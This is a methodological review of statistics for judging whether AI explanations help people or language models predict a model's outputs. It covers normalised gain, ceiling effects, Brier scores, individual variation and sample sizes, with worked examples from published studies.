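Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. These made up about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the target model, and the rate was highest for Qwen 3 0.6B. They call these explanations "highly misleading", but the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway. A better measure of harm would count only those the predictors had got right without the explanation.

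### When little headroom is left

Normalised gain becomes unstable as the baseline approaches 100%, because it depends on fewer and fewer errors. The formula can also be written as:

normalised gain = 1 − (error rate with explanation ÷ baseline error rate)

Suppose researchers collect 200 independent predictions with the explanation and 200 without it. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for three possible results.

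| Accuracy | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% → 70% | +10 (1 to 19) | 25% (2% to 43%) |
| 90% → 95% | +5 (0 to 10) | 50% (−4% to 76%) |
| 96% → 97% | +1 (−3 to 5) | 25% (−112% to 73%) |

The first and last rows have the same normalised gain, but the last row's is based on 8 errors without the explanation and 6 with it. That normalised gain has by far the widest interval in the table, even though the row's raw gain has the narrowest. Mayne and colleagues also warn about this problem and advise choosing predictors and cases with it in mind.

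The formula divides by zero when someone's baseline is 100%. Leaving out everyone with a perfect baseline avoids this, but it removes the people who least needed the explanation. *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations* (Bao, 2006) instead gives a normalised gain of 1 to anyone who scores 100% both times. In a test of explanations, this would give the largest possible gain to someone whose predictions hadn't improved.

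Losses can also distort an average, because a gain can't exceed 100% of the headroom but a loss can. Someone who falls from 95% to 75% has a normalised gain of −400%, and a few such people can outweigh everyone else. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) note in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* that a student's normalised gain can be as low as about −3,200%.

*Normalized change* (Marx and Cummings, 2007) instead divides each loss by the largest possible loss, so the fall from 95% to 75% becomes −20 ÷ 95, or −21%. This keeps every score between −100% and 100%, but near the ceiling small gains count for far more than small losses. Suppose two people each get 19 out of 20 at first, and then by chance one gets 20 and the other 18. Their normalised changes are +100% and −5%, which average +47%, so an explanation that did nothing would seem to have removed almost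 half the errors.

No formula can make up for questions that were too easy. If people predicting 100 outputs make five errors without an explanation and two with it, the normalised gain is 60%, but it is based on a difference of only three answers. The 95 questions people already get right can reveal harm if the explanation misleads people, but they can't reveal any benefit. A test with very few difficult cases also can't distinguish an explanation that would help with many kinds of difficult case from one that would help with only a few. To find out, researchers have to run another test with harder questions.

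### Averaging over people

Researchers can work out a group's normalised gain from its average accuracy, or they can calculate one for each person and average the results. The two methods can disagree even about whether there was a gain. Suppose one person improves from 90% to 100% and another falls from 50% to 40%:

average of individual gains = (100% − 20%) ÷ 2 = +40%

gain from average accuracy = (70 − 70) ÷ (100 − 70) = 0%

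Together, the two people made as many correct predictions with the explanation as without it. The average is still +40% because the first person could improve by only 10 points, so each extra correct answer counted five times as much as each one the second person lost. Marx and Cummings's version also gives +40%, because the second person could have lost at most 50 points, the same amount they could have gained.

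The average of individual gains can also be the lower of the two. In Bao's data from a physics class of 105 students, it was 0.364, while the gain from class averages was 0.435. Students with lower first scores tended to improve more, but their improvements counted for less in the average of individual gains because they had more headroom.

PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, recommends averaging individual gains because a teacher can then compare one student's gain with the class average. For a test of explanations, however, using the group's average accuracy is usually safer because it keeps people with perfect baselines in the analysis and avoids dividing anyone's gain by a tiny headroom. To show how people differed, researchers can plot each person's raw change. *Practitioner's guide to social network analysis* (2018) similarly recommends looking at the distribution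 of individual gains, because a few outliers can distort the average in a small class.

A group's score can still rise when the explanation makes some correct predictions wrong, so researchers should count these losses separately. The same problem occurs in teaching. In *Losing it*, Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2010) found that some Harvard physics students answered questions correctly on the first test but incorrectly on the second, and that students with lower first scores lost more correct answers.

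### Comparing groups with different baselines

Hake's main argument for normalised gain was that it allowed fair comparisons, because in his data it was not correlated with classes' first scores. Later studies have had different results. Nissen and colleagues analysed physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics tests from 4,551 students on 89 courses, and found that courses with higher first scores tended to have higher normalised gains, with a correlation of 0.43. They found no reliable correlation between first scores and Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of students' scores instead of by the headroom.

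Nissen and colleagues compared men and women in 43 courses, and the result depended on the measure. Men started with higher scores in 41 of the courses. They gained more than women in 33 courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's d. Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start with high scores. Their evidence doesn't fully establish this, because well-prepared students may really learn more, and Cohen's d has its own problems near a ceiling, where the spread of scores shrinks.

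Suppose explanations raise experts' prediction accuracy from 80% to 88% and novices' from 60% to 72%. Experts have the larger normalised gain (40% against 30%), although novices improved by more percentage points (12 against 8) and the gap between the groups narrowed from 20 points to 16.

Normalising can also favour groups with low baselines. If an explanation brought everyone up to 80%, a group that started at 40% would have a normalised gain of 67%, and one that started at 70% would have a gain of 33%. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) found a similar pattern in its data, where students' final scores were unrelated to their first ones. It also describes a published defence of normalised gain, which holds that another ability, such as scientific reasoning, may raise both the first score and the normalised gain, so a correlation between the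 two would reflect a real difference between students. The correlation alone can't show whether it comes from such a difference or from the normalising.

Predictors with different baselines can still differ after their gains are normalised, as Mayne and colleagues' results show. With explanations, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% as a predictor, a normalised gain of 34%, while Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%. Gemini 3 Flash may have gained less because it had already worked out some of what the explanations contained, but it also made far fewer predictions and may have faced a different mix of cases.

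A similar problem can arise when researchers train a target model and then retest it. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour matched what they did, in some cases by changing the behaviour to fit the description. Such training could also make a model easier to predict without an explanation. Suppose it raised the baseline from 70% to 80%, while accuracy with explanations stayed at 85%. NSG would fall from 50% to 25%, although people could predict the model just as well with explanations as before and better without them. Other researchers have begun to use NSG, for example in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), so anyone comparing methods by this score should check whether the baseline changed.

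### When the target model answers inconsistently

So far, the calculations have assumed that a perfect predictor would score 100%. When the target model answers inconsistently, the highest attainable accuracy is lower and should take the place of 100%:

adjusted normalised gain = raw gain ÷ (highest attainable accuracy − baseline accuracy)

If the baseline is 85%, the maximum is 90% and people score 88% with the explanation, the ordinary normalised gain is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. The adjusted gain is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

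To estimate the maximum, researchers can run the target model many times on each question and record how often it gives its most common answer. The best possible strategy is always to predict that answer. If a model gives its most common answer in ten out of ten runs on one question, nine out of ten on a second and six out of ten on a third, the maximum for those questions is:

(100% + 90% + 60%) ÷ 3 = 83.3%

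With few runs per question, this method overestimates the maximum. For a model that answers yes or no at random, the true maximum is 50%, but in five runs its most common answer will make up 69% of the answers on average. Researchers can avoid this by finding the most common answer in half of the runs and counting how often it appears in the other half. That estimate may be slightly too low, because the most common answer in the first half is sometimes not the one the model is most likely to give.

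Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B repeatedly in this way. A perfect predictor would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Given each model's baseline, these figures correspond to maximum accuracies of about 93.6% and 97.4%. The table shows the results of replacing 100% in the formula with these maximums.

| Target model | Raw gain | NSG | Adjusted normalised gain |
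|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 10.3 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.1 | 34.9% | 38.4% |

The two models score almost the same before the adjustment, but Qwen3-32B is about 7 points ahead after it. For both models, inconsistent answers did not cause most of the remaining errors, so better explanations could in principle have prevented many of them. However, an explanation of one case can't be expected to reveal everything about another, so the true limit for any realistic explanation is probably lower.

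The adjustment shrinks the denominator, which makes the score even less stable near the ceiling. In a small test, a lucky group can even exceed the estimated maximum. Researchers should therefore report the maximum separately so that readers can see how much the adjustment matters. Alternatively, they can ask people to predict the model's most common answer. This largely removes the limit, but it tests whether people know the model's usual behaviour rather than whether they can predict a particular response.

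### Asking for probabilities

An explanation can make someone rightly more certain without changing her yes/no prediction. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the model will say yes, and the explanation raises this to 90%. She predicts yes both times, so her accuracy can't improve. If researchers ask for the probability itself, they can measure the change with the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

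The outcome is 1 if the model outputs yes and 0 if it outputs no, and lower scores are better. Her score improves from 0.16 to 0.01 if the model outputs yes, and worsens from 0.36 to 0.81 if it outputs no.

The average Brier score is lowest when people state the true probability, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The table shows this for a model that outputs "yes" nine times out of ten.

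| Stated probability of yes | Accuracy of predicting yes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Accuracy is at its maximum in all three rows, but the Brier score halves when the person's stated probability rises from 60% to 90%. The remaining 0.09 comes from the model's inconsistency. Researchers can remove that part by running the model repeatedly and comparing the stated probability with how often it answers yes, instead of with a single answer.

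Comparing frequencies would also help with explanations that express uncertainty. In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily" between two groups that differed only in sex. A single answer to a second dilemma can't show whether that was true. If the choice was arbitrary, GPT-5.2 should choose each group about equally often over many runs.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used probabilities in an automated test with GPT-4 as the predictor. GPT-4 estimated the probability that a target model would answer yes, and this estimate was compared with the probability taken directly from the model. The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest estimates, but its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite. The Brier score is therefore more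 practical with people, who often say they are 100% sure. Averaged over 12 topics, none of the four explanation methods tested made GPT-4's predictions better than they were with no explanation. The coarseness of yes/no scoring can't explain this result, because the test compared probabilities. However, the target models were small ones from 2023, so the result may not apply to current models.

Scoring probabilities can also reveal harm that doesn't show up in accuracy. In Hong and Roth's human trial, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants rated their confidence but didn't state probabilities. If their ratings had meant that they were 65% sure of each prediction at first and 90% sure later, their average Brier score would have worsened from 0.24 to 0.30 because they would have become much too confident.

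Some people find probabilities hard to estimate and need practice questions first, and many will use only round numbers. Asking for probabilities also leaves a ceiling on the measured gain, because people who are already correct and 99% sure have almost no room to improve.

### What to report

Researchers should always report accuracy with and without the explanation. Readers can calculate the raw gain, the normalised gain and the change in log-odds from those two figures, but they can't recover the accuracies from a normalised gain alone. For example, researchers might report that people predicted 80% of outputs correctly without explanations and 85% with them, a raw gain of 5 points (95% interval 1 to 9) and a normalised gain of 25% (5% to 42%).

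Researchers can get an interval for the normalised gain by resampling both people and questions, as Hase and Bansal did, and recalculating the two accuracies and the normalised gain each time. Dividing the ends of the raw gain's interval by the headroom is not enough, because the headroom depends on the baseline, which is also an estimate. If some resamples have a baseline of 100%, or the interval extends far below −100%, the normalised gain is too unstable to be useful and researchers should report only the raw gain.

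Researchers should also report whether they calculated the normalised gain from group averages or individual scores, and whether the denominator assumes a maximum of 100%. Because the scores can rank explanations differently, researchers should choose the main one before collecting data. The raw gain is a sensible default, and they can report the normalised gain as well for comparison with studies that had different baselines.

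## Measuring how much the benefit differs between people

An average gain of 2 points could mean that everyone improves slightly, or that one person in ten improves by 20 points and nobody else improves. In the second case, it would be worth finding out who benefits and why. Individual gains vary widely in most experiments, but much of this variation can come from chance, so it doesn't show that explanations help some people and not others.

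### How much spread chance produces

A person with a 60% chance of predicting each output correctly won't get exactly 12 out of 20 every time. Her score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, which means that it will fall within 11 points of 60% about two-thirds of the time. The change between two such scores varies even more, because luck affects both:

one score: √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) ≈ 11.0 points

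change between two scores: √2 × 11.0 ≈ 15.5 points

If explanations had no effect on anyone, about one person in five would still improve by 15 points or more by chance, and about one in five would get worse by at least that much. The spread from chance is usually a little smaller than this, because luck matters less on questions that almost everyone gets right or wrong, and because people who see the same questions twice often repeat their answers.

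Real differences between people add to the spread from chance. The two combine through their squares, which are called variances:

observed spread² = real spread² + chance spread²

The table assumes that people's real gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and that their accuracy is about 60%.

| Questions in each round | Spread from chance | Observed spread | Share of the observed variance that is real |
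|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.9 | 24.1 | 17% |
| 20 | 15.5 | 18.4 | 29% |
| 50 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 51% |
| 100 | 6.9 | 12.2 | 68% |
| 200 | 4.9 | 11.1 | 81% |

The last column also shows how much to trust one person's result. Suppose the average gain on a 20-question test is 5 points and one person gains 30. The best estimate of her real gain is 5 + 0.29 × (30 − 5), or about 12 points. To measure individual gains reliably, researchers would need about 200 questions in each round, more than most people will answer.

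Researchers can check whether any of the spread is real by splitting the questions in half and calculating each person's gain on each half. If some people benefit more than others, those who gain more on one half should tend to gain more on the other. But with 20 questions and a real spread of 10 points, the correlation between the halves would be only about 0.17, and researchers would need about 270 people to detect it reliably.

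### An experiment where people clearly differed

Baer and colleagues wanted to know how much an explanation's faithfulness affects people's predictions, so they designed a task where they could set the faithfulness exactly. They asked 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree to predict whether an AI system would assign line graphs to Class A or Class B.

The AI system was simulated. One stretch of each line, 15% of its length, contained either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). The rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar amounts, which made the important stretch hard to spot. A heatmap marked where to look, but participants had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered.

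The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw heatmaps centred on the correct stretch. The other three saw heatmaps shifted sideways, so that they overlapped the correct stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs, with feedback after each prediction, and then predicted the outputs for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would score 50%. The heatmaps remained visible throughout.

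The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Overlap | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Spread from chance | Real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 10.3 | 21 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 10.8 | 14 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 11.1 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 11.2 | 6 |

In the first row, the real spread is √(23.7² − 10.3²), or about 21 points, so chance accounts for little of the variation. In the last row, chance accounts for most of the variation. Even if all 48 people in that group had been equally accurate, a standard deviation of 12.5 points or more would have occurred about one time in nine.

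Mean accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% overlap than with 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). It was 6.6 points lower with 85% overlap than with 100%, but this difference is less certain (interval 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher). Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55% overlap, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

With fully correct heatmaps, participants formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one close to guessing. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly. If 45% of people had a real accuracy of 92% and the rest were guessing, the mean would be 69% and the real spread 21 points, almost the same as in the experiment. Yet nobody would have a real accuracy near 69%. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people in the high cluster. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

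Some participants predicted well without naming the right rule. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI system used. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 mentioned peaks or valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 named no pattern. The 11 who didn't name the right rule were probably not lucky, because someone who guesses has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, or used a different rule that often gave the same answer, but one short written response isn't enough to tell which.

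Naming the rule was a better sign of accurate prediction when the heatmaps were fully correct. In that group, 12 of the 14 people who named it were high scorers, compared with 8 of 17 in the group with 85% overlap. With less accurate heatmaps, knowing the rule is less useful because the heatmap sometimes points to the wrong part of the line.

Asking people for their opinions was a poor way to find out who had learned to predict the system. With 55% overlap, where average accuracy was barely above guessing, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were close to zero among those who scored below 80%.

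The main limitation is that every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment shows how much people's accuracy varied but not how much their gains varied. The lines were hard to classify without a heatmap, so the high scorers probably gained a lot, but some of them might have noticed the peaks and valleys unaided. A group without heatmaps would also have shown whether the shifted heatmaps failed to help or made people's predictions worse by drawing attention to the wrong place.

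### An experiment where chance could explain the spread

Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, measured individual gains. Their target model labelled Amazon reviews on the page for a chocolate bar as anomalous if they described a product other than chocolate bars or were too generic to be useful.

The 241 participants were students and staff at the researchers' university. They took a version of Hase and Bansal's forward test, with 20 examples to study and the same 10 reviews to label before and after the explanations. Each person saw one of three types of explanation:

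- **Term frequency** pointed out words in the review that were common in reviews of the product, or noted that there were none.
- **SHAP**, a feature attribution method, listed the five words that had influenced the output most.
- **GPT-3**, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a justification from the review and its label, with no access to how the target model worked.

The paper gives a standard deviation after each average. The table adds approximate 95% intervals for the average gain, calculated from those figures. The printed group sizes add up to 244 instead of 241, but this barely changes the intervals.

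| Explanation | People | Baseline accuracy | With explanation | Average gain (95% interval) | Standard deviation of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | 78 | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 (−6.3 to −0.5) | 12.7 |
| SHAP | 89 | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 (−3.4 to 2.4) | 13.8 |
| GPT-3 | 77 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 (−2.8 to 3.6) | 14.3 |

None of the explanations clearly helped. The interval for the loss with term frequency excludes zero, but the p-value rises from about .02 to .06 after correction for three comparisons. Participants later ranked term frequency as the most useful of the three types, by a small margin.

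Chance could have produced nearly all of the variation in participants' scores, although Novoa-Paradela and colleagues interpret the large standard deviations as a sign that participants differed a great deal. On a 10-question test, the score of someone with a 73% chance of answering each question correctly has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The baseline scores had standard deviations of 13.0 to 15.2 points.

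The same is true of the gains. People saw the same questions twice, so many of their answers probably stayed the same. Suppose each person switched between right and wrong on two of the ten questions, with either direction equally likely. Each switch would move the score up or down by 10 points, so the standard deviation of the gains would be 10 × √2, or about 14 points. The observed spread is therefore about what random changes to two answers would produce.

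The researchers also divided the results by participants' field, combining all three types of explanation:

| Field | People | Baseline accuracy | With explanation | Average gain (95% interval) | Standard deviation of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and architecture | 87 | 76.3% | 73.9% | −2.4 (−5.1 to 0.3) | 12.9 |
| Social and legal sciences | 77 | 72.2% | 69.5% | −2.7 (−5.7 to 0.3) | 13.0 |
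| Natural sciences | 33 | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 (−0.3 to 9.3) | 13.5 |
| Arts and humanities | 23 | 68.7% | 67.8% | −0.9 (−9.1 to 7.3) | 19.0 |
| Health sciences | 17 | 72.0% | 71.3% | −0.7 (−6.0 to 4.6) | 10.3 |

Natural scientists were the only group to improve, but this is weak evidence that a person's field matters. One group out of five will often stand out by chance, and a single test of whether the five fields differ at all, calculated from the figures in the table, gives a p-value of about .12. Another experiment could reasonably test the hypothesis that scientific training helps people use explanations, although engineers, who also have technical training, got slightly worse.

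### Modelling people and questions together

Subtracting the spread from chance works well for a quick check, but it treats every question as equally hard. A mixed-effects logistic model is more accurate because it uses each individual answer and allows for differences between both people and questions. In its simplest useful form, it is:

log-odds of a correct prediction = α + aᵢ + qⱼ + (β + bᵢ) × E

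- **α** is the log-odds for an average person on an average question without an explanation.
- **aᵢ** is how much better or worse person i is than average at predicting the target model.
- **qⱼ** is how much easier or harder question j is than average.
- **E** is 1 if the person has the explanation and 0 if not.
- **β** is the average benefit of the explanation.
- **bᵢ** is how far person i's benefit departs from that average.

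Researchers usually assume that aᵢ, qⱼ and bᵢ each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they estimate each curve's width. The width of the curve for bᵢ shows how much the benefit really differs between people. If that width is close to zero, the explanation helps everyone about equally, even if the raw gains vary widely.

Suppose α is 0.41 and β is 0.44, so the explanation raises an average person's accuracy on an average question from 60% to 70%. If bᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of people have a benefit between −0.06 and 0.94. With a benefit in that range, someone who starts at 60% would end up between 59% and 79%. About one person in five would do worse with the explanation than without it.

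As described earlier, the model also pulls extreme individual estimates towards the average, especially when someone has answered few questions. Hase and Bansal used a related model for baseline accuracy, so that a group that scored low at first by chance would not appear to have improved more than it had. Their intervals were still wide.

To estimate bᵢ, researchers must test each person both with and without the explanation. If each person sees only one condition, researchers can't distinguish a large benefit from existing skill at the task. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, had each of 335 people make 72 test predictions. Some saw no explanations, and the rest made half of their predictions with explanations visible and half without. Their mixed-effects model allowed for differences in participants' overall accuracy. They don't describe a term for how much each person benefited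 from seeing the explanation, although their data would allow one.

In a before-and-after test, bᵢ also includes differences in how practice and tiredness affect people, so researchers again need a group that completes both rounds without explanations. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points in that group and 18 points in the explained group. If the benefit of the explanation is unrelated to the other causes of change, its real spread is:

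√(18² − 15²) ≈ 10 points

This comparison requires a large sample because standard deviations are hard to estimate precisely. Researchers would need about 240 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between standard deviations of 15 and 18 points.

### Why people who start low seem to benefit most

When researchers plot each person's gain against baseline accuracy, people with the lowest baselines usually seem to gain the most. This can happen even if the explanation is useless, because of regression to the mean. People with very low scores have usually been unlucky as well as less able, and their luck is unlikely to be as bad the second time.

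For example, suppose everyone has a real accuracy of 60% and takes two 20-question tests, and the explanation has no effect. About a quarter of people will get 10 or fewer right on the first test. They will average about 46% on that test and 60% on the second, so they will seem to gain 14 points. The quarter who get 14 or more right on the first test will average about 74% on it and seem to lose 14 points. Across the group, the correlation between first score and gain will be about −0.7.

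Score ceilings produce a similar pattern, but unlike with regression to the mean, the difference in points gained is real. An explanation that corrects the same share of everyone's errors adds more points for people who start low, because they make more errors.

Researchers can avoid regression to the mean by using one set of baseline questions to sort people into low and high starters and another to measure the gain. Bad luck on the first set then has no effect on the gain. Alternatively, they can compare low starters who got explanations with low starters who took the test twice without them. If the first group gains 20 points and the second gains 14, the explanations account for about 6 points.

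Neither method removes the effect of a ceiling, which calls for harder questions or, where there are none, normalised gains.

### Using the same explanation in different ways

Some of the real variation probably comes from what people do with an explanation. Before their main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted the outputs of AI models, such as one that rated wine from chemical measurements. Some explanations showed how strongly each measurement supported the output, but not which output that was. Students used these importance scores in several ways:

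- Some picked out the most important measurements and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values.
- Others worked out which rating each measurement favoured, and weighed up the total.
- A few looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the measurements themselves. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol.
- Some became confused and went back to predicting from a few measurements, as people did when they had no explanation.

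Other explanations also showed which rating each measurement favoured. Everyone used these in the same way, by adding up the evidence on each side.

The researchers then wrote a program to imitate each strategy and checked which program best matched each person's answers in the main experiment. When people saw importance scores, weighing up the total was the best match in 37% to 39% of cases, depending on the dataset, and ignoring the explanation was the best match in 22% to 35%. People who weighed up the total made the most accurate predictions. Random answering was the best match for 14.2% of participants.

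These results suggest why the same explanation might help one person and not another, but they don't show that choosing a better strategy causes better predictions. The researchers inferred each person's strategy from the same answers they used to measure accuracy, so someone who predicted well for another reason would tend to match a program that predicts well. With only 18 answers in each part of the test, a person using a weak strategy can also look much like someone who is guessing. An experiment that taught different strategies to randomly chosen groups would provide stronger evidence.

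When the explanations showed which rating each measurement favoured, everyone's answers fit a strategy of adding up the evidence, except those best explained by guessing. This was partly because the total almost gives away the output. When the researchers hid these explanations, only 32% to 65% of people kept using the strategy from memory, and the rest went back to relying on a few measurements. This leakage can therefore hide differences between people that appear when they predict without seeing the explanation.

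Differences in memory may be one reason the benefit varies. *Rules or Weights?* reports a think-aloud study of 24 students in which explanations gave a number to multiply each measurement by. One student said he could remember all the numbers and didn't need to see them again, while another remembered only the first. Some students did rough multiplication, and others just remembered whether each measurement pushed the output up or down. The paper doesn't report how accurate the students were, because the experimenters had given them some guidance.

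### Expertise, numeracy and need for cognition

Researchers have often suggested that explanations help some types of people more than others. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) proposed three characteristics that might matter: expertise in data science, numeracy, and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Numerate people may be better able to use detailed information such as weights, and people with a high need for cognition may be more willing to work through it.

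There is little direct evidence on whether any of these affects how accurately people predict an AI system's outputs, because most studies measure something else. In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, people who were better with numbers rated an AI system as more interpretable, but such ratings are a poor guide to how well people predict outputs. The study also gives researchers reason to be cautious about self-reported expertise, since people who reported more experience with data science tended to score lower on the numeracy test, even though they rated their own mathematical ability more highly.

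Research on need for cognition has mostly measured the quality of people's decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* summarises earlier findings that people with a high need for cognition make better decisions with AI support than people with a low one. They also benefit more when they see only an explanation and must decide without the AI system's recommendation. Working out a decision from an explanation is somewhat like predicting an output from it, so the same people might gain more in a prediction test. But someone can make better decisions by knowing more about the subject, without being any better at predicting the AI system's outputs.

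In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) come closer to measuring understanding. They showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three types of explanation. The managers judged whether five statements about the dashboard were true, false or impossible to tell. When the explanation listed the features that mattered most for each applicant, managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as high improved from 1.98 to 3.35 correct answers on average. Those with medium ratings rose from 2.75 to 2.95, and those with low ratings fell from 2.70 to 2.48.

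Knowledge of AI may help people use explanations, at least of this type, but part of the high-rated group's gain could be regression to the mean. The group had the lowest baseline, which surprised the researchers enough that they suspected some bias in the group. If its first score was low by chance, regression to the mean would explain a rise to about 2.7, the level of the other groups, but not to 3.35. The questions also tested whether managers could read a dashboard correctly, which is different from predicting how it would rank a new applicant.

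Baer and colleagues recorded whether their participants had a technical background, but didn't report whether it was related to accuracy. They suggest that future studies examine expertise in the subject. Researchers who run prediction tests could easily add a short numeracy test, as long as they give it before the explanations and state in advance how they expect numeracy to affect the benefit. They would then add the product of each person's numeracy score and E to the mixed-effects model to test whether the benefit rises with numeracy.

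### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed depends on the size of the gain and the spread of individual changes. For a before-and-after test with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual .05 threshold, it is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of changes ÷ gain)²

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting an average gain of 2 points takes:

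n = (2.8 × 15 ÷ 2)² ≈ 440 people

Reliably detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 70 people, and detecting a gain of 10 points would take about 18. Hong and Roth's trial had 28 volunteers and an average gain of 2 points. With that many people, a test like this could reliably detect only gains of about 8 points or more.

Asking each person more questions also helps, because it reduces the spread from chance. Suppose that with 20 questions in each round, the 15-point standard deviation combines 14 points from chance and 5 points from real differences between people. With 80 questions, chance would contribute only 7 points, the standard deviation would fall to 8.6, and about 145 people would be enough to detect a 2-point gain. But the study would need more predictions in total, and people might get tired and stop trying.

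Testing whether one type of person benefits more takes far larger samples. To detect a 2-point difference between the average gains of two equal groups, such as people with high and low numeracy, researchers would need about 880 people in each group, four times as many in total as they would need to detect a 2-point average gain. Most studies with a few dozen people in each subgroup can detect only very large differences.

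Researchers also have to guess the standard deviation in advance, and they can easily guess too low. Baer and colleagues planned for 17.3 points, assuming that accuracy would be spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which they considered cautious. But scores in two distant clusters vary more than scores spread evenly between them, and the actual standard deviation with fully correct heatmaps was 23.7 points. That group would have needed almost twice as many people to reach the planned precision. A pilot study can reveal such clusters early.

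If everyone answers the same 20 questions, the average gain depends partly on which questions the researchers happened to choose, and adding more people doesn't fix this. Suppose the explanation's benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points from one question to another. Even with thousands of people, the 95% interval for the average gain on questions of that type would be about ±4.4 points, too wide to detect a 2-point gain. Drawing a different set of questions for each person from a pool of 500 would reduce that uncertainty to about ±0.9 points.

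## Using language models in place of human predictors

Detecting a gain of 2 points can take hundreds of people, so most human trials compare only a few explanation methods. Language models can make the same kinds of prediction for much less money. In a human trial by Mills and colleagues, ten labellers worked 40 hours each to cover 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes of labour per prompt. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to run 24,560 versions of an experiment for about $7, which comes to roughly 490,000 predictions at 20 per version.

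Programs are also easier to test repeatedly. They don't get tired, they don't improve with practice if they start afresh each time, and other researchers can rerun an experiment with exactly the same predictor. But when the explanations are for people, these advantages matter only if the program's results are a good guide to people's.

### Training a predictor or prompting one

One option is to train a program on examples of the target model's inputs, outputs and explanations, then test it on new inputs. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) did this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, with target models that judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. They trained some predictors with explanations and one without, and measured the gain from explanations as the difference in F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts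 both missed cases and false alarms).

The predictors trained with explanations also saw an explanation of each test input. Sun and colleagues thought this was safe because the explanations only pointed to words already in the input. But the choice of words can reveal the output, as in Im and colleagues' bird heatmap example.

The other option is to prompt an existing language model with instructions and a few examples. It needs no further training, and it can read written explanations and use general knowledge, as people do. But it can also use that knowledge to answer the original question, without learning anything about the target model.

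A trained predictor shows whether an explanation contains information that a program can learn to use. But the information may be in a form that people can't use, or people may need far more examples than the program did to learn how to use it.

### Trained predictors with less headroom than people

SimEvals (short for simulated evaluations) uses trained programs to screen explanations before they are tested on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* introduced the method in 2022 and compared its results with Hase and Bansal's human results on income records. LIME ranked first and Anchor second for both the program and people. The table shows the gains, calculated from the published accuracies.

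| | Program, 16 training examples | Program, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Gain with LIME | +11.9 | +11.3 | +11.2 |
| Gain with Anchor | +6.9 | +5.0 | +5.1 |
| Normalised gain with LIME | 67% | 100% | 38% |
| Normalised gain with Anchor | 39% | 44% | 17% |

The raw gains are similar, but the program had much less room to improve. LIME removed two-thirds of the program's errors after 16 training examples and all of them after 1,000, compared with 38% of people's errors. These normalised gains suggest that the program used the explanations much more effectively than people did, helped by seeing them during the test. It was therefore probably a worse imitation of people than the raw gains alone would suggest.

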